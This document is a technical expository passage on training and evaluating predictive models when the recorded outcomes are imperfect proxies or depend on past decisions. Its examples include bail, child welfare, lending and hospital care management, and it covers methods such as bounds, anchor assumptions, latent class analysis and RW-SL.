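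They also proved that if two groups have equal error rates on recorded outcomes, their error rates on outcomes without treatment are equal only if certain terms balance exactly. This is unlikely if officials treat one race more readily at the same level of risk, or if the treatment works better for one group. In the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes, because the agency investigated Black families more often. In the doubly robust test, it was well calibrated for both Black and White families.

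### Assumptions behind the correction

Training on untreated people can recover the risk without treatment because

P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x) = P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x, D = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 0).

The first equality requires **ignorability** (also called unconfoundedness or exchangeability), which means that the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same recorded features. The second requires **consistency**, which means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision taken, and that decisions about one person don't affect another's outcome. The last expression also requires **positivity**, which means that some people with features x went untreated. Without them, there are no data from which to estimate the expression.

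When a decision grants an opportunity, developers train the model only on people who received it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes this restriction as a concrete fix with no equivalent for measurement error, but reports that language models often fail to apply it without guidance.

Developers can check their records for violations of positivity. If doctors had enrolled every patient like Clara, the hospital would have no examples of such patients without the programme. Guerdan and colleagues consider positivity a reasonable assumption in many settings, because an organisation has little need for a model when the decision is already certain. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving such cases out, but a model built without them shouldn't be used to score them either.

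Guerdan and colleagues consider ignorability the most demanding assumption, and records alone can't confirm it. It fails in the bail example, where judges release only defendants with a relative's offer. Coston and colleagues argue that it may be reasonable for the hotline, because the data include most of what screeners use. But some of what a screener hears on the phone may never enter the database. If two calls look identical in the data and screeners investigate the one that sounded more worrying, the screened-out calls will be the safer ones, and even the counterfactual model would underestimate the risk.

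A trial that assigns decisions at random satisfies ignorability by design, but few courts or child welfare agencies could run one.

### Bounds when past decision-makers knew more

Without ignorability, the data no longer determine a single risk, but they may still narrow it to a range. Rambachan and colleagues define a *confounding function*, δ(x), as the difference in risk between people whose outcomes are missing and people with the same features whose outcomes are known. For bail, the true risk on release is

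P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x) · δ(x),

where μ₁(x) is the re-arrest rate among released defendants and π₀(x) is the share detained. In the example with the relatives' offers, this is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The court can calculate 0.1 and 0.5 from its files, but not 0.4.

With no assumption about δ, anywhere from none to all of the detained half might have been re-arrested if released. The true risk is therefore between 0.05 and 0.55, which is too wide a range to be much use. To narrow it, an analyst can assume that detained defendants are at least as risky as released ones, but no more than Γ times as risky. If Γ is 2, the range is 0.1 to 0.15. This excludes the true risk because the detained defendants were actually five times as risky, so the bounds are reliable only if the analyst chooses Γ well.

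Random assignment of cases to judges can provide firmer limits. Suppose that of every 100 defendants with a certain record, a lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of those are re-arrested. If released, the other 10 might all have been re-arrested, or none, so the risk of re-arrest is between 18 and 28 per cent. Because the court assigns cases randomly, the same range applies to defendants with that record who come before stricter judges.

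The analyst can also use a related outcome that is available for everyone, such as default on a credit card when the bank wants to predict default on a mortgage. The analyst must then assume that the two outcomes agree equally often for accepted and rejected applicants.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method with Γ to 372,346 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. The bank funded about a third, and 2 per cent of those borrowers defaulted within five months. Some of the unfunded applicants had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because they had a better one elsewhere. Unseen information can therefore come from the person being scored as well as from the decision-maker.

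One study compared a score trained only on funded loans with a cautious score that gave each applicant the highest risk possible if unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as funded ones. If the bank had funded the safest third of applications, switching scores would have changed the decision for 10.1 per cent of all applications. A standard score's AUC was 0.637 if there were no unseen factors, but could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 if unfunded applicants were up to 1.5 times as likely to default.

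The bounds can also test a claim about fairness. The standard score's mean squared error was 24 per cent higher for applicants with below-median incomes. This difference could disappear only if we allow that unfunded applicants might be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. People who know the loan market can debate whether that is plausible. The conclusion also depends on the measure of accuracy, because the score's AUC hardly differed between income groups (0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher ones).

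### Comparing two ways of deciding

An organisation may only need to know whether a new policy would be better than its current one, which can be easier to establish than how good either is. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out that cases neither policy selects can't affect the difference in accuracy between the two, even if the outcomes of those cases are unknown.

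Suppose doctors tested 100 of 1,000 patients for a disease. An algorithm would also test 100, including 50 of the same people. We know the results only for the patients the doctors tested. Of the 50 patients tested only by the doctors, 30 had the disease, so the doctors were right about 30 and the algorithm would have been right about 20. The algorithm could be right about anywhere from none to all of the 50 patients that only it would test. Its accuracy is therefore between 6 percentage points lower than the doctors' and 4 points higher.

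Neither policy would test the remaining 850 patients, so for each of them the two policies are either both right or both wrong. An analyst who first calculates a range for each policy separately ignores this. If 35 of the 50 patients whom both would test had the disease, the doctors' accuracy could be anything from 6.5 to 96.5 per cent, and the algorithm's from 5.5 to 95.5 per cent. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the algorithm could be anywhere from 91 percentage points worse to 89 points better.

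Guerdan and colleagues applied their method to the public data from the care management audit. They compared past enrolment decisions, in which doctors saw the risk score, with a policy of enrolling everyone whose score exceeded a cut-off. They compared the two on negative predictive value, the share of patients turned away who don't have the outcome. They had to assume a limit on how much unseen factors could have changed a patient's odds of enrolment.

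The algorithm alone did worse than doctors using it in every subgroup except White patients under 65, for whom the result was inconclusive. With separate ranges, only the result for patients aged 65 and over was conclusive. Guerdan and colleagues caution that the analysis was narrow and used synthetic data, so it doesn't settle which policy is better. Their method also doesn't address the possibility that the recorded outcome is a poor proxy.

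### Enrolment and the errors in the cost proxy

A decision can change the proxy's errors as well as the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues may have found an example in the same hospital data, where error rates were unusual among enrolled patients. They used the number of active chronic conditions as a stand-in for need. They counted costs and conditions as high if they were above the 55th percentile, the level at which the hospital asked doctors to consider a patient.

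| Patients | False positive rate | False negative rate | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 0.38 | 48,784 |
| Not enrolled | 0.37 | 0.39 | 48,332 |
| Enrolled | 0.64 | 0.13 | 452 |

The rates for all patients say almost nothing about enrolled ones, who make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

If closer supervision of enrolled patients explains the difference, a hospital that judges the programme by costs could wrongly conclude that enrolment made patients sicker. Suppose half of the patients in each group have high need. Then 49 per cent of those not enrolled would have high costs, compared with about 76 per cent of those enrolled.

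The programme may instead have selected patients who would have had high costs anyway. Suppose enrolment had no effect on costs. The false positive rate among enrolled patients would still be 0.64 if, among patients without high need, the hospital had enrolled those with high costs at three times the rate of the others. To explain the false negative rate, the ratio among patients with high need would have to be about four. Both ratios are plausible in a programme that used predicted costs to choose its patients.

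Chance is a less likely explanation, although few patients were enrolled. Even if only 100 of the 452 did not have high need, the margin of error around 0.64 would be about 0.09, far less than the gap between 0.64 and 0.37.

The synthetic records preserve the averages and correlations of the real ones, but the software that generated them might have created the pattern. To check this, Guerdan and colleagues ran the released data through the same software again. The rates for enrolled patients barely changed, at 0.65 and 0.14. This makes a software artefact less likely, but ruling it out would require the original records. The released data also lack the features needed to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme.

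The re-analysis probably doesn't undermine the audit's findings on race, because Obermeyer and colleagues had checked whether the programme affected Black and White patients differently and found no sign that it did.

Whatever caused the difference in error rates, training only on patients who were not enrolled would not fix the cost proxy. The model would no longer treat the programme's effect as low need, but it would still learn from costs, with error rates of 0.37 and 0.39. Guerdan and colleagues therefore developed a method that corrects for both problems together.

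## Estimating how often the proxy is wrong

To correct a model for errors in the proxy, developers need values for α and β, which a hospital can't calculate from its own files without outside information. Suppose the files show that 25 per cent of patients have high costs. That could be because 25 per cent have high need and costs identify them perfectly. The files could look the same if 30 per cent had high need, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, or if 50 per cent did, with α = 0 and β = 0.5.

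### Two points on a line

Under the error formula, the proxy's probability rises in a straight line with the true risk, from α when the risk is 0 to 1 − β when the risk is 1. Two points determine a line, so a developer who knows the true risk at two different points can work out both error rates. Guerdan and colleagues call knowledge of one such point an anchor assumption and describe three kinds.

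A *min anchor* assumes that some kind of patient has no risk of the target outcome. These patients have the lowest proxy probability, which equals α because every positive record among them is a mistake. A *max anchor* assumes that some kind of patient is certain to have the outcome, such as patients with a disease confirmed by biopsy. These patients have the highest proxy probability, which equals 1 − β. A *base rate anchor* uses the average true risk in the population, which corresponds to the average proxy probability. Researchers have estimated the average true risk for outcomes such as undiagnosed heart disease and unreported crime.

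| Outside knowledge | Point on the line |
|---|---|
| Min anchor, or a known α | True risk 0, proxy probability α |
| Max anchor, or a known β | True risk 1, proxy probability 1 − β |
| Base rate anchor | Average true risk, average proxy probability |

The developer needs knowledge from two different rows. Combining a min anchor with a known α adds nothing, because both give the same point. If the two points have true risks r₁ and r₂ and proxy probabilities c₁ and c₂, the slope of the line is

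s = (c₂ − c₁)/(r₂ − r₁),

and the error rates are α = c₁ − s · r₁ and β = 1 − α − s.

Suppose the lowest proxy probability is 0.1, the average is 0.25, and the base rate of high need is 0.3 according to a medical study. A min anchor gives α = 0.1. The slope is (0.25 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0) = 0.5, so β = 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Min and max anchors apply to everyone with the same recorded features. One patient's biopsy result can therefore support a max anchor only if the features include the result or something that guarantees it. If the decision affects the proxy's errors, each decision needs its own pair of anchors. The base rate for enrolment, for instance, is the share of all patients who would have high need if the hospital enrolled everyone. A randomised trial might supply that figure, but an ordinary health survey can't.

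### When an anchor is wrong

In the example, suppose the highest true risk is 0.8 because no kind of patient is certain to have high need. The highest proxy probability is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A developer who relies on a max anchor will conclude that β = 0.5 when it is 0.4. The table shows this and other mistakes.

| Anchors used | Mistake | Estimated α | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and base rate | None | 0.10 | 0.40 |
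| Min and max | The highest true risk is 0.8, not 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Base rate and max | The highest true risk is 0.8, not 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Min and base rate | The study puts the base rate at 0.25, not 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Min and base rate | The lowest true risk is 0.05, not 0 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

With the error rates in the second row, every corrected risk would be 25 per cent too high. A hospital that meant to enrol patients with a true risk of at least 0.5 would enrol patients with a true risk as low as 0.4. In the fourth row, an error of 5 percentage points in the study's base rate moves β by 10 percentage points.

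Max anchors are especially doubtful when the outcome is in the future. Guerdan and colleagues used data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon to estimate the risk of a new chronic condition within a year. The lowest risk was almost zero, but the highest was only about 0.85 without the offer of insurance and 0.81 with it. Their results depended heavily on which anchors they used. They could check the anchors only because they had treated the recorded diagnoses as the target outcome and created a faulty proxy from them. A developer who has only the proxy can't run this check.

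Even a correct min or max anchor is hard to use with few records, because the lowest and highest of many estimated probabilities are partly extreme by chance. An average is much more stable, which is a reason to prefer base rates where a good study exists.

### Prior knowledge about who gets missed

A single pair of anchors yields one α and one β for everyone who received the same decision, but error rates may differ among those people. For example, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 per cent of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. If there are no false diagnoses, a 10 per cent diagnosis rate implies a true diabetes rate of about 14 per cent among uninsured people and 12 per cent among insured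 people.

Mikhaeil and colleagues build such knowledge into a Bayesian measurement model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, which expresses what the analyst considers plausible, and updates it using the data. The model is hierarchical, with one layer for how a person's features influence the true outcome and another for how the true outcome influences the proxy. In the diabetes model, each person has a hidden level of severity. People above zero have diabetes but are diagnosed only above a higher threshold, which is higher still for the uninsured. The thresholds can't be estimated from diagnoses alone, so Mikhaeil and colleagues set them using the published estimates.

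One test of the measurement model used a national survey in which people report their diagnoses and have their blood sugar measured, which reveals diabetes they don't know about. Two ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and including insurance status as a feature made the predictions worse. The measurement model, also trained on diagnoses, closely matched a model trained on actual diabetes status. This was a favourable case, because other researchers had already measured how many diabetics go undiagnosed in each group.

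Nobody has comparable figures for crime, so Mikhaeil and colleagues used simulated data in which arrests depended on both a person's behaviour and the policing of their neighbourhood. Arrest records can't determine some quantities, such as how neighbourhood policing relates to criminal behaviour, so their estimates depend largely on the prior however many records there are. For other quantities, the data usually outweigh the prior as records accumulate. With priors centred on the true values, the model predicted behaviour about as well as one trained on the behaviour itself. When the priors were centred on wrong values, its accuracy fell, and a wrong prior about the link between policing and behaviour produced errors that varied systematically by neighbourhood.

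When prior knowledge is weak, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying these values and checking how much the predictions change. If a court's predictions differ widely across the plausible values, the data can't support a single risk score.

### Several imperfect proxies

For a developer with several proxies, how often they agree can help in estimating how often each is wrong. Suppose a hospital has three yes-or-no indicators of heart failure: a diagnosis code, a prescription and a laboratory result. *Latent class analysis* assumes that each patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, with or without the disease. It estimates the base rate and error rates that best fit how often each combination of indicators occurs.

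The classical version requires conditional independence. Among patients with the disease, a mistake in one indicator must not make a mistake in another more or less likely, and the same must hold among patients without it. Any agreement beyond chance then comes from the disease itself. If p is the base rate, the covariance between two proxies is

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = p(1 − p) · (1 − α₁ − β₁) · (1 − α₂ − β₂).

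Accurate proxies therefore agree more. But a single pair isn't enough to tell which proxy is more accurate, because the covariance depends only on the product of the last two terms. A third proxy adds two more pairs to compare.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) explains why at least three proxies are needed. Three yes-or-no proxies have eight possible combinations. Their shares add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each proxy). Two proxies provide only three numbers for five unknowns. The analyst must also assume that at least one proxy is better than chance, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with the two classes swapped.

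*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two proxies. The method applies the same two tests to two populations with different base rates. Each population provides three numbers, and the resulting six are enough to solve for the six unknowns if each test has the same error rates in both populations. A hospital couldn't use enrolled and unenrolled patients as its two populations, for example, because the error rates of the cost proxy appear to differ between them.

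Conditional independence fails when proxies share a source of error. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, but 100 of the 200 never see a doctor, so all three indicators miss them. Each indicator independently misses 10 per cent of the other 100, and there are no false positives. Latent class analysis will fit these data perfectly with a base rate of 10 per cent and β = 0.1 for each indicator. Those estimates are correct for the outcome "ill and seen by a doctor", which all three indicators measure. But the true base rate of illness is 20 per cent, and each indicator misses 110 of the 200 ill patients, so β is 0.55.

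With four or more proxies, the data provide more numbers than the model has unknowns, so analysts can test whether the independence model fits. Egami and Shin warn that passing this test doesn't prove independence. In the example, the model would fit just as well with a fourth indicator that also depends on seeing a doctor.

Egami and Shin relax the classical assumption by requiring errors to be independent only among cases with the same observed features. Their main application is texts labelled by several language models, which may all mislabel the same difficult passages. If the features capture that difficulty, the models' errors can still be independent among equally difficult texts. This wouldn't solve the problem in the heart failure example, even if the hospital recorded every visit. All three indicators are always negative for patients who made no visits, whether or not they are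 ill, so the indicators can't help identify which of these patients are ill.

One method estimates how a hidden label relates to other variables without any expert labels. It was tested in a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, using generated labels with independent errors. Treating the majority vote of the three best labels as the truth produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the correct answer only 2 per cent of the time. The new method's intervals contained it 95 per cent of the time.

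They also tried real labels for 1,412 online complaints in China, to study whether officials passed complaints about wrongdoing up to their superiors. Expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.04 for this relationship. Labels from single language models gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39, while the combination of three gave −0.84. The combination's confidence intervals contained the expert figure in 86 per cent of repeated samples, much better than any single model but short of the intended 95 per cent. Two of the three labels came from GPT models, so shared errors may explain the shortfall. Egami and Shin advise choosing proxies that are likely to go wrong in different ways, even if some are less accurate.

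The same idea works for proxies that are amounts rather than yes-or-no records. *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) is the journal version of their work on the care management data. It reports that a score based on eight health measures cut the racial gap from 0.96 chronic conditions to 0.05. The model also assumes that the eight measures are independent once a patient's health is known. This is hard to accept, because avoidable costs are part of total costs, and several other measures depend on visits to a doctor. If all eight understated illness in patients who rarely see a doctor, a real gap could remain without showing up in the comparison.

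### Learning from experts who agree

Many organisations also have records of what their experts decided. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses such records to improve the labels for a child welfare hotline. The usual proxy, placement outside the home, misses children who are in danger but are not removed from home. The paper therefore uses the call workers' decision as the label in cases where the workers would agree with each other, and placement in all other cases.

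Only one worker handled each call, so the records don't directly show whether workers would agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the workers' decisions. Where the model is confident, they use influence functions to estimate how much each past case contributed to the prediction, and therefore whose decisions it depends on. They infer that workers would agree if the prediction depends on the decisions of many of them, since one that depends on only one or two workers may reflect just those people's habits. The check is needed because workers on night shifts may get different calls from their colleagues.

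Workers treated some calls as high-risk that a model trained on placements did not. Adding the workers' inferred agreement to the labels significantly improved precision for these cases. The approach can also help where positivity fails. If workers always screen out a certain kind of call, the agency never learns what an investigation would have found, but the workers' agreement can supply a label.

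Expert agreement can also act as an anchor. If every worker would investigate a certain kind of call, and they are right that all the children concerned are in danger, those calls are a max anchor. If 30 per cent of those calls led to placement, β would be 0.7.

The method depends on the workers being right. If they all mistake poverty for neglect, they will agree just as strongly. The method would replace correct labels with ones that reflect a shared prejudice, and the calculation of β would count safe children in poor families as cases that the proxy missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't show whether workers who agree are right. They suggest comparing results between demographic groups to look for warning signs, but say this isn't conclusive. The choice of whether to use the method therefore has to rest on knowledge of how the experts work.

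### When the labels are people's ratings

Human ratings are easier to study than medical or police records because several people can rate the same item and rate it again later. Chew and colleagues used repeated ratings to examine whether a task has one true answer per item. In their data, four annotators labelled how 500 pairs of sentences relate and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged the pooled labels and explanations in a blinded review.

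Whether a judge accepts a label should depend mainly on the item's difficulty if each item has one true answer, and more on who is judging whom if annotators have different truths. Chew and colleagues found a standard deviation, on their model's scale, of 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items, and 0.48 between particular pairings of annotator and judge. They conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth.

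The evidence for this is modest, because there were only four judges and items varied almost as much as judges did. A strict judge may also reject more labels without having a different idea of the truth. But if Chew and colleagues are right, latent class analysis would be unsuitable for such a task, because it assumes one hidden answer per item and would count a consistent minority interpretation as an error.

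A single rater may also consider more than one answer reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem for language models that replace human raters in evaluating the output of other AI systems. Developers usually check such a judge by combining several human ratings of each item into one "gold" label and measuring how often the judge agrees with it.

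Suppose 100 people must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic. Thirty consider only "yes" reasonable, 30 consider only "no" reasonable, and 40 could accept either. If 30 of those 40 choose "yes", the result is 60 per cent "yes". A comment that 60 people consider clearly toxic and 40 clearly harmless would get the same result. If a language model rates the first comment many times with the same 30-30-40 split, but answers "no" whenever it could accept either answer, it will answer "yes" only 30 per cent of the time and appear to disagree with the people.

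Guerdan and colleagues separate this effect from ordinary mistakes with the equation

O = F(Eθ*).

Here θ* is the distribution of the sets of answers that raters would consider reasonable if they rated carefully. E contains the probabilities of mistakes, much as α and β do for a yes-or-no proxy. F describes how raters choose one answer from their set, and O is the distribution of answers that developers see. As with α and β, developers can't determine θ*, E and F from O alone.

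In an experiment with five commercial language models rating toxicity, the usual checks selected a model that performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. To avoid this, developers can ask raters for every answer they consider reasonable, or add a "maybe" option for raters to use when both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable. Developers have to do this when they collect the ratings, because a forced "yes" doesn't show whether the rater would also have accepted "no".

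## Training a model on the proxy to predict the target outcome

Developers who have values for α and β can use them to correct a model. The simplest way is to train it on the proxy as usual and then solve the error formula for the true risk:

η*(x) = (η(x) − α)/(1 − α − β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.8. But scores learned from limited data are inexact and can fall below α. A score of 0.05 would become −0.1, which is not a probability. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan and colleagues build the correction into training instead. They adjust the penalty for wrong predictions to account for errors in the proxy, and weight records differently to account for past decisions.

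### A loss that allows for errors in the record

A learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. The loss is ℓ(1) if the outcome occurs and ℓ(0) if it does not. Guerdan and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, so for a predicted probability f, ℓ(1) = −ln f and ℓ(0) = −ln(1 − f). A prediction of 0.8 then has a loss of 0.22 if the outcome occurs and 1.61 if it doesn't.

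The algorithm should use the loss for Y*, but it has only Y. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to replace ℓ with a surrogate loss, ℓ̃, that depends on the record but equals the true loss on average. The record is positive with probability 1 − β for a person with the target outcome and with probability α for a person without it, so the surrogate loss has to satisfy two equations:

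(1 − β) · ℓ̃(1) + β · ℓ̃(0) = ℓ(1)

α · ℓ̃(1) + (1 − α) · ℓ̃(0) = ℓ(0).

Solving them gives the loss for a positive and a negative record:

ℓ̃(1) = [(1 − α) · ℓ(1) − β · ℓ(0)]/(1 − α − β)

ℓ̃(0) = [(1 − β) · ℓ(0) − α · ℓ(1)]/(1 − α − β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the denominator is 0.5. A recorded 1 costs 1.8 · ℓ(1) − 0.8 · ℓ(0), and a recorded 0 costs 1.2 · ℓ(0) − 0.2 · ℓ(1). For someone who has the target outcome, the average is

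0.6 · [1.8 · ℓ(1) − 0.8 · ℓ(0)] + 0.4 · [1.2 · ℓ(0) − 0.2 · ℓ(1)] = ℓ(1),

because the two ℓ(0) terms cancel. For someone who doesn't have it, the average is

0.1 · [1.8 · ℓ(1) − 0.8 · ℓ(0)] + 0.9 · [1.2 · ℓ(0) − 0.2 · ℓ(1)] = ℓ(0).

With the same numbers, the proxy is positive for 50 of 100 people whose true risk is 0.8. The surrogate loss over the 50 positive and 50 negative records adds up to 80 · ℓ(1) + 20 · ℓ(0), which equals the ordinary loss for 80 true cases and 20 non-cases. The best prediction for the group is therefore 0.8, although only half of the records are positive.

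The correction works on average, but the surrogate loss for a single record can be negative. If the model predicts 0.8 for someone with a positive record, the loss is −0.89, and it falls without limit as the prediction approaches 1. A flexible model trained on few records can therefore reach a very low average loss by predicting values near 1 for individual people who happen to have positive records.

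Natarajan and colleagues put a number on this instability. A small change in a prediction can change the surrogate loss by up to

(1 + |α − β|)/(1 − α − β)

times as much as it changes the original loss. The factor is 2.6 in the example and 5 if both error rates are 0.4. Their guarantee for the trained model includes a term that grows in proportion to this factor and, for simple linear models, shrinks with the square root of the number of records. To keep that term constant when the factor is 2.6, developers would need almost seven times as many records. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the cost in practice may be lower.

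An organisation that needs only a yes-or-no classification can use a second method from Natarajan and colleagues. It keeps the original loss but weights positive records by 0.65 and negative records by 0.35 in this example. This has the same effect as lowering the cut-off on the proxy from 0.5 to 0.35. It classifies people correctly at a true cut-off of 0.5 but does not give their true risks.

Natarajan and colleagues tested both methods by flipping labels at random. In their best-known result, accuracy on an artificial data set was over 88 per cent with 40 per cent of labels flipped, compared with about 91 per cent with none flipped. Both error rates were 0.4, so the two weights were equal and the corrected method was the same as an ordinary classifier. The result therefore shows that label errors at equal rates matter little at a cut-off of 0.5, and it is not evidence for the correction.

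On six benchmark data sets with the same share of flipped labels, models trained with the surrogate loss were between 57 and 83 per cent accurate. On four of the six, this was within about 3 percentage points of the accuracy from always guessing the more common class. Accuracy was much higher, between 70 and 88 per cent, when 20 per cent of labels were flipped.

### Re-weighting by the chance of treatment

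The surrogate loss assumes one true risk per person and one pair of error rates, but both can depend on the decision. Guerdan and colleagues therefore train a separate model for each decision, d, using only the people who received it. To predict risk without care management, for example, they would train on patients who were not enrolled.

Those patients may not resemble the ones the model will score. In the earlier example, doctors had enrolled 90 of 100 patients like Clara and 10 of 100 like Dan, so the unenrolled group contains 10 patients like Clara and 90 like Dan. Guerdan and colleagues correct the mix by giving each record the weight

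w(x) = P(D = d)/P(D = d | X = x).

The denominator is the chance that a person with features x received decision d. For patients like Clara, the chance of not being in the programme was 0.1, compared with 0.5 for all 200 patients, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each patient like Dan gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. After weighting, each type counts as 50 patients, which matches their equal shares in the whole population. The doubly robust test for child welfare models used similar weights to evaluate a finished model, whereas here the weights affect how the model learns.

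The weights matter most when the model is too simple to fit every kind of patient. The simplest model would give all patients the same score. If it were trained on the unenrolled patients' true outcomes without weights, it would predict a risk of 0.33, because most of them are like Dan. With weights it would predict 0.45, the correct average for the whole population without the programme. Given enough data, a model that can learn a separate score for each type would predict 0.6 for Clara and 0.3 for Dan with or without weights. The weights would then only make the predictions less stable, because each of the 10 patients like Clara counts five times.

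### Why one correction is not enough

So far, Clara and Dan's hospital has had perfect records of emergency admissions. Now suppose that its records for unenrolled patients contain errors. It misses 40 per cent of these patients' emergency admissions, since they may go to other hospitals, and wrongly records an emergency admission for 10 per cent of those who had none. The records are correct for enrolled patients because the programme's nurses follow up. The table shows what different models would learn with unlimited data. The true risks without the programme are 0.6 for Clara and 0.3 for Dan.

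| Model | Training outcomes | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional proxy | Recorded outcomes of all patients | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Unconditional target | True outcomes of all patients | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Conditional proxy | Recorded outcomes of unenrolled patients | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Surrogate loss | Recorded outcomes of unenrolled patients, corrected for errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The first three models have the names Guerdan and colleagues use in their experiments. Both unconditional models rank Dan above Clara because they mix risks with and without the programme. Perfect records don't correct this ranking, as the second row shows. The conditional proxy ranks the two correctly but understates Clara's risk, so a hospital that enrolled everyone with a predicted risk of at least 0.5 would turn her away.

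If the hospital only wanted to fill a fixed number of places with the patients at highest risk, the conditional proxy would be good enough, because with constant error rates the correction stretches the scores without changing their order. The hospital does need the correction if it ranks patients by how much the programme would help them, since the error rates differ between enrolled and unenrolled patients. The programme reduces Clara's risk by 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2, but her uncorrected score is only 0.2 lower with the programme than without it. Dan's uncorrected score is 0.05 higher with the programme, although the programme has no effect on his risk.

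### The steps of the algorithm

Guerdan and colleagues call their method "re-weighted risk minimization with a surrogate loss", or RW-SL. For each decision d, it works as follows:

1. Divide the records randomly into three parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate α and β for decision d. This means training a model of the proxy on people who received d and then applying two anchor assumptions, such as a patient group with no risk and a known base rate. If reliable error rates are available from elsewhere, developers can skip this step.
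3. Use the second part to train a model that predicts the decision from the features x. Its predictions supply the weights w(x).
4. In the third part, keep only the people who received d, and find the model f that minimises

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ̃(f(xᵢ), Yᵢ),

where n is the number of people kept and ℓ̃ uses the error rates for decision d.

Dividing the records prevents chance patterns in one set of people from affecting all three steps, but leaves less data for each step. Guerdan and colleagues therefore give a version in which the parts swap roles and the algorithm averages the results.

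They prove that the quantity in the last step equals, on average, the loss the model would have if someone could compare its predictions with Y*_d for the entire population. The proof requires ignorability, positivity and consistency, the usual conditions for estimating potential outcomes. It also requires correct weights and error rates, and the error rates must be the same for everyone who received the same decision. The proof doesn't cover how much data the method needs.

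### A simulation with known answers

Guerdan and colleagues first tested RW-SL on simulated people, for whom they knew both potential target outcomes. The task was to predict the target outcome without treatment. Each person had a single feature, and the risk rose and fell in waves as the feature increased, with a different curve for each treatment decision. The chance of treatment ranged from 15 to 85 per cent. Only untreated people's records contained errors, with rates α₀ and β₀ that always added to 0.4.

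Besides the models in the previous table, the experiment included a version of the method without the weights and an ideal model, which no real developer could train, fitted directly to the target outcomes without treatment. All the models were small neural networks. The table gives the percentage of cases each classified correctly after training on 60,000 samples, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | α₀ = 0, β₀ = 0.4 | α₀ = 0.1, β₀ = 0.3 | α₀ = 0.2, β₀ = 0.2 | α₀ = 0.3, β₀ = 0.1 | α₀ = 0.4, β₀ = 0 |
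|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional proxy | 54.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| Unconditional target | 61.6 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
| Conditional proxy | 51.4 | 68.2 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| Surrogate loss without weights, estimated rates | 72.4 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 65.9 |
| RW-SL, estimated rates | 69.1 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 64.6 |
| Surrogate loss without weights, known rates | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
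| RW-SL, known rates | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Ideal model | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 76.9 |

With known error rates, RW-SL came within 2 to 5 percentage points of the ideal model in every column. The two unconditional models and the conditional proxy had stopped improving in accuracy by 50,000 samples. More data would not have helped them, because their remaining errors came from learning the wrong quantity.

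A developer would normally have to estimate the error rates, and with estimated rates RW-SL scored only 65 to 69 per cent. It still beat the conditional proxy by 18 points when all the errors were false negatives and by about 3 when all were false positives, but it lost in two of the five settings. The loss at α₀ = 0.1 and β₀ = 0.3 was small enough to be chance, but the loss with equal rates was more than 8 points. When the rates were equal, RW-SL was slightly behind the conditional proxy even if it was given the true rates, because equal errors leave a cut-off of 0.5 in the right place and so leave little to correct. A developer with good reason to think the two rates are similar, and who needs a cut-off near 0.5, may do better without the correction.

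Across all five settings, RW-SL with estimated rates was right in an average of 66.9 per cent of cases, compared with 64.9 per cent for the conditional proxy. This is a small gain for a method that needs two additional models and two anchor assumptions.

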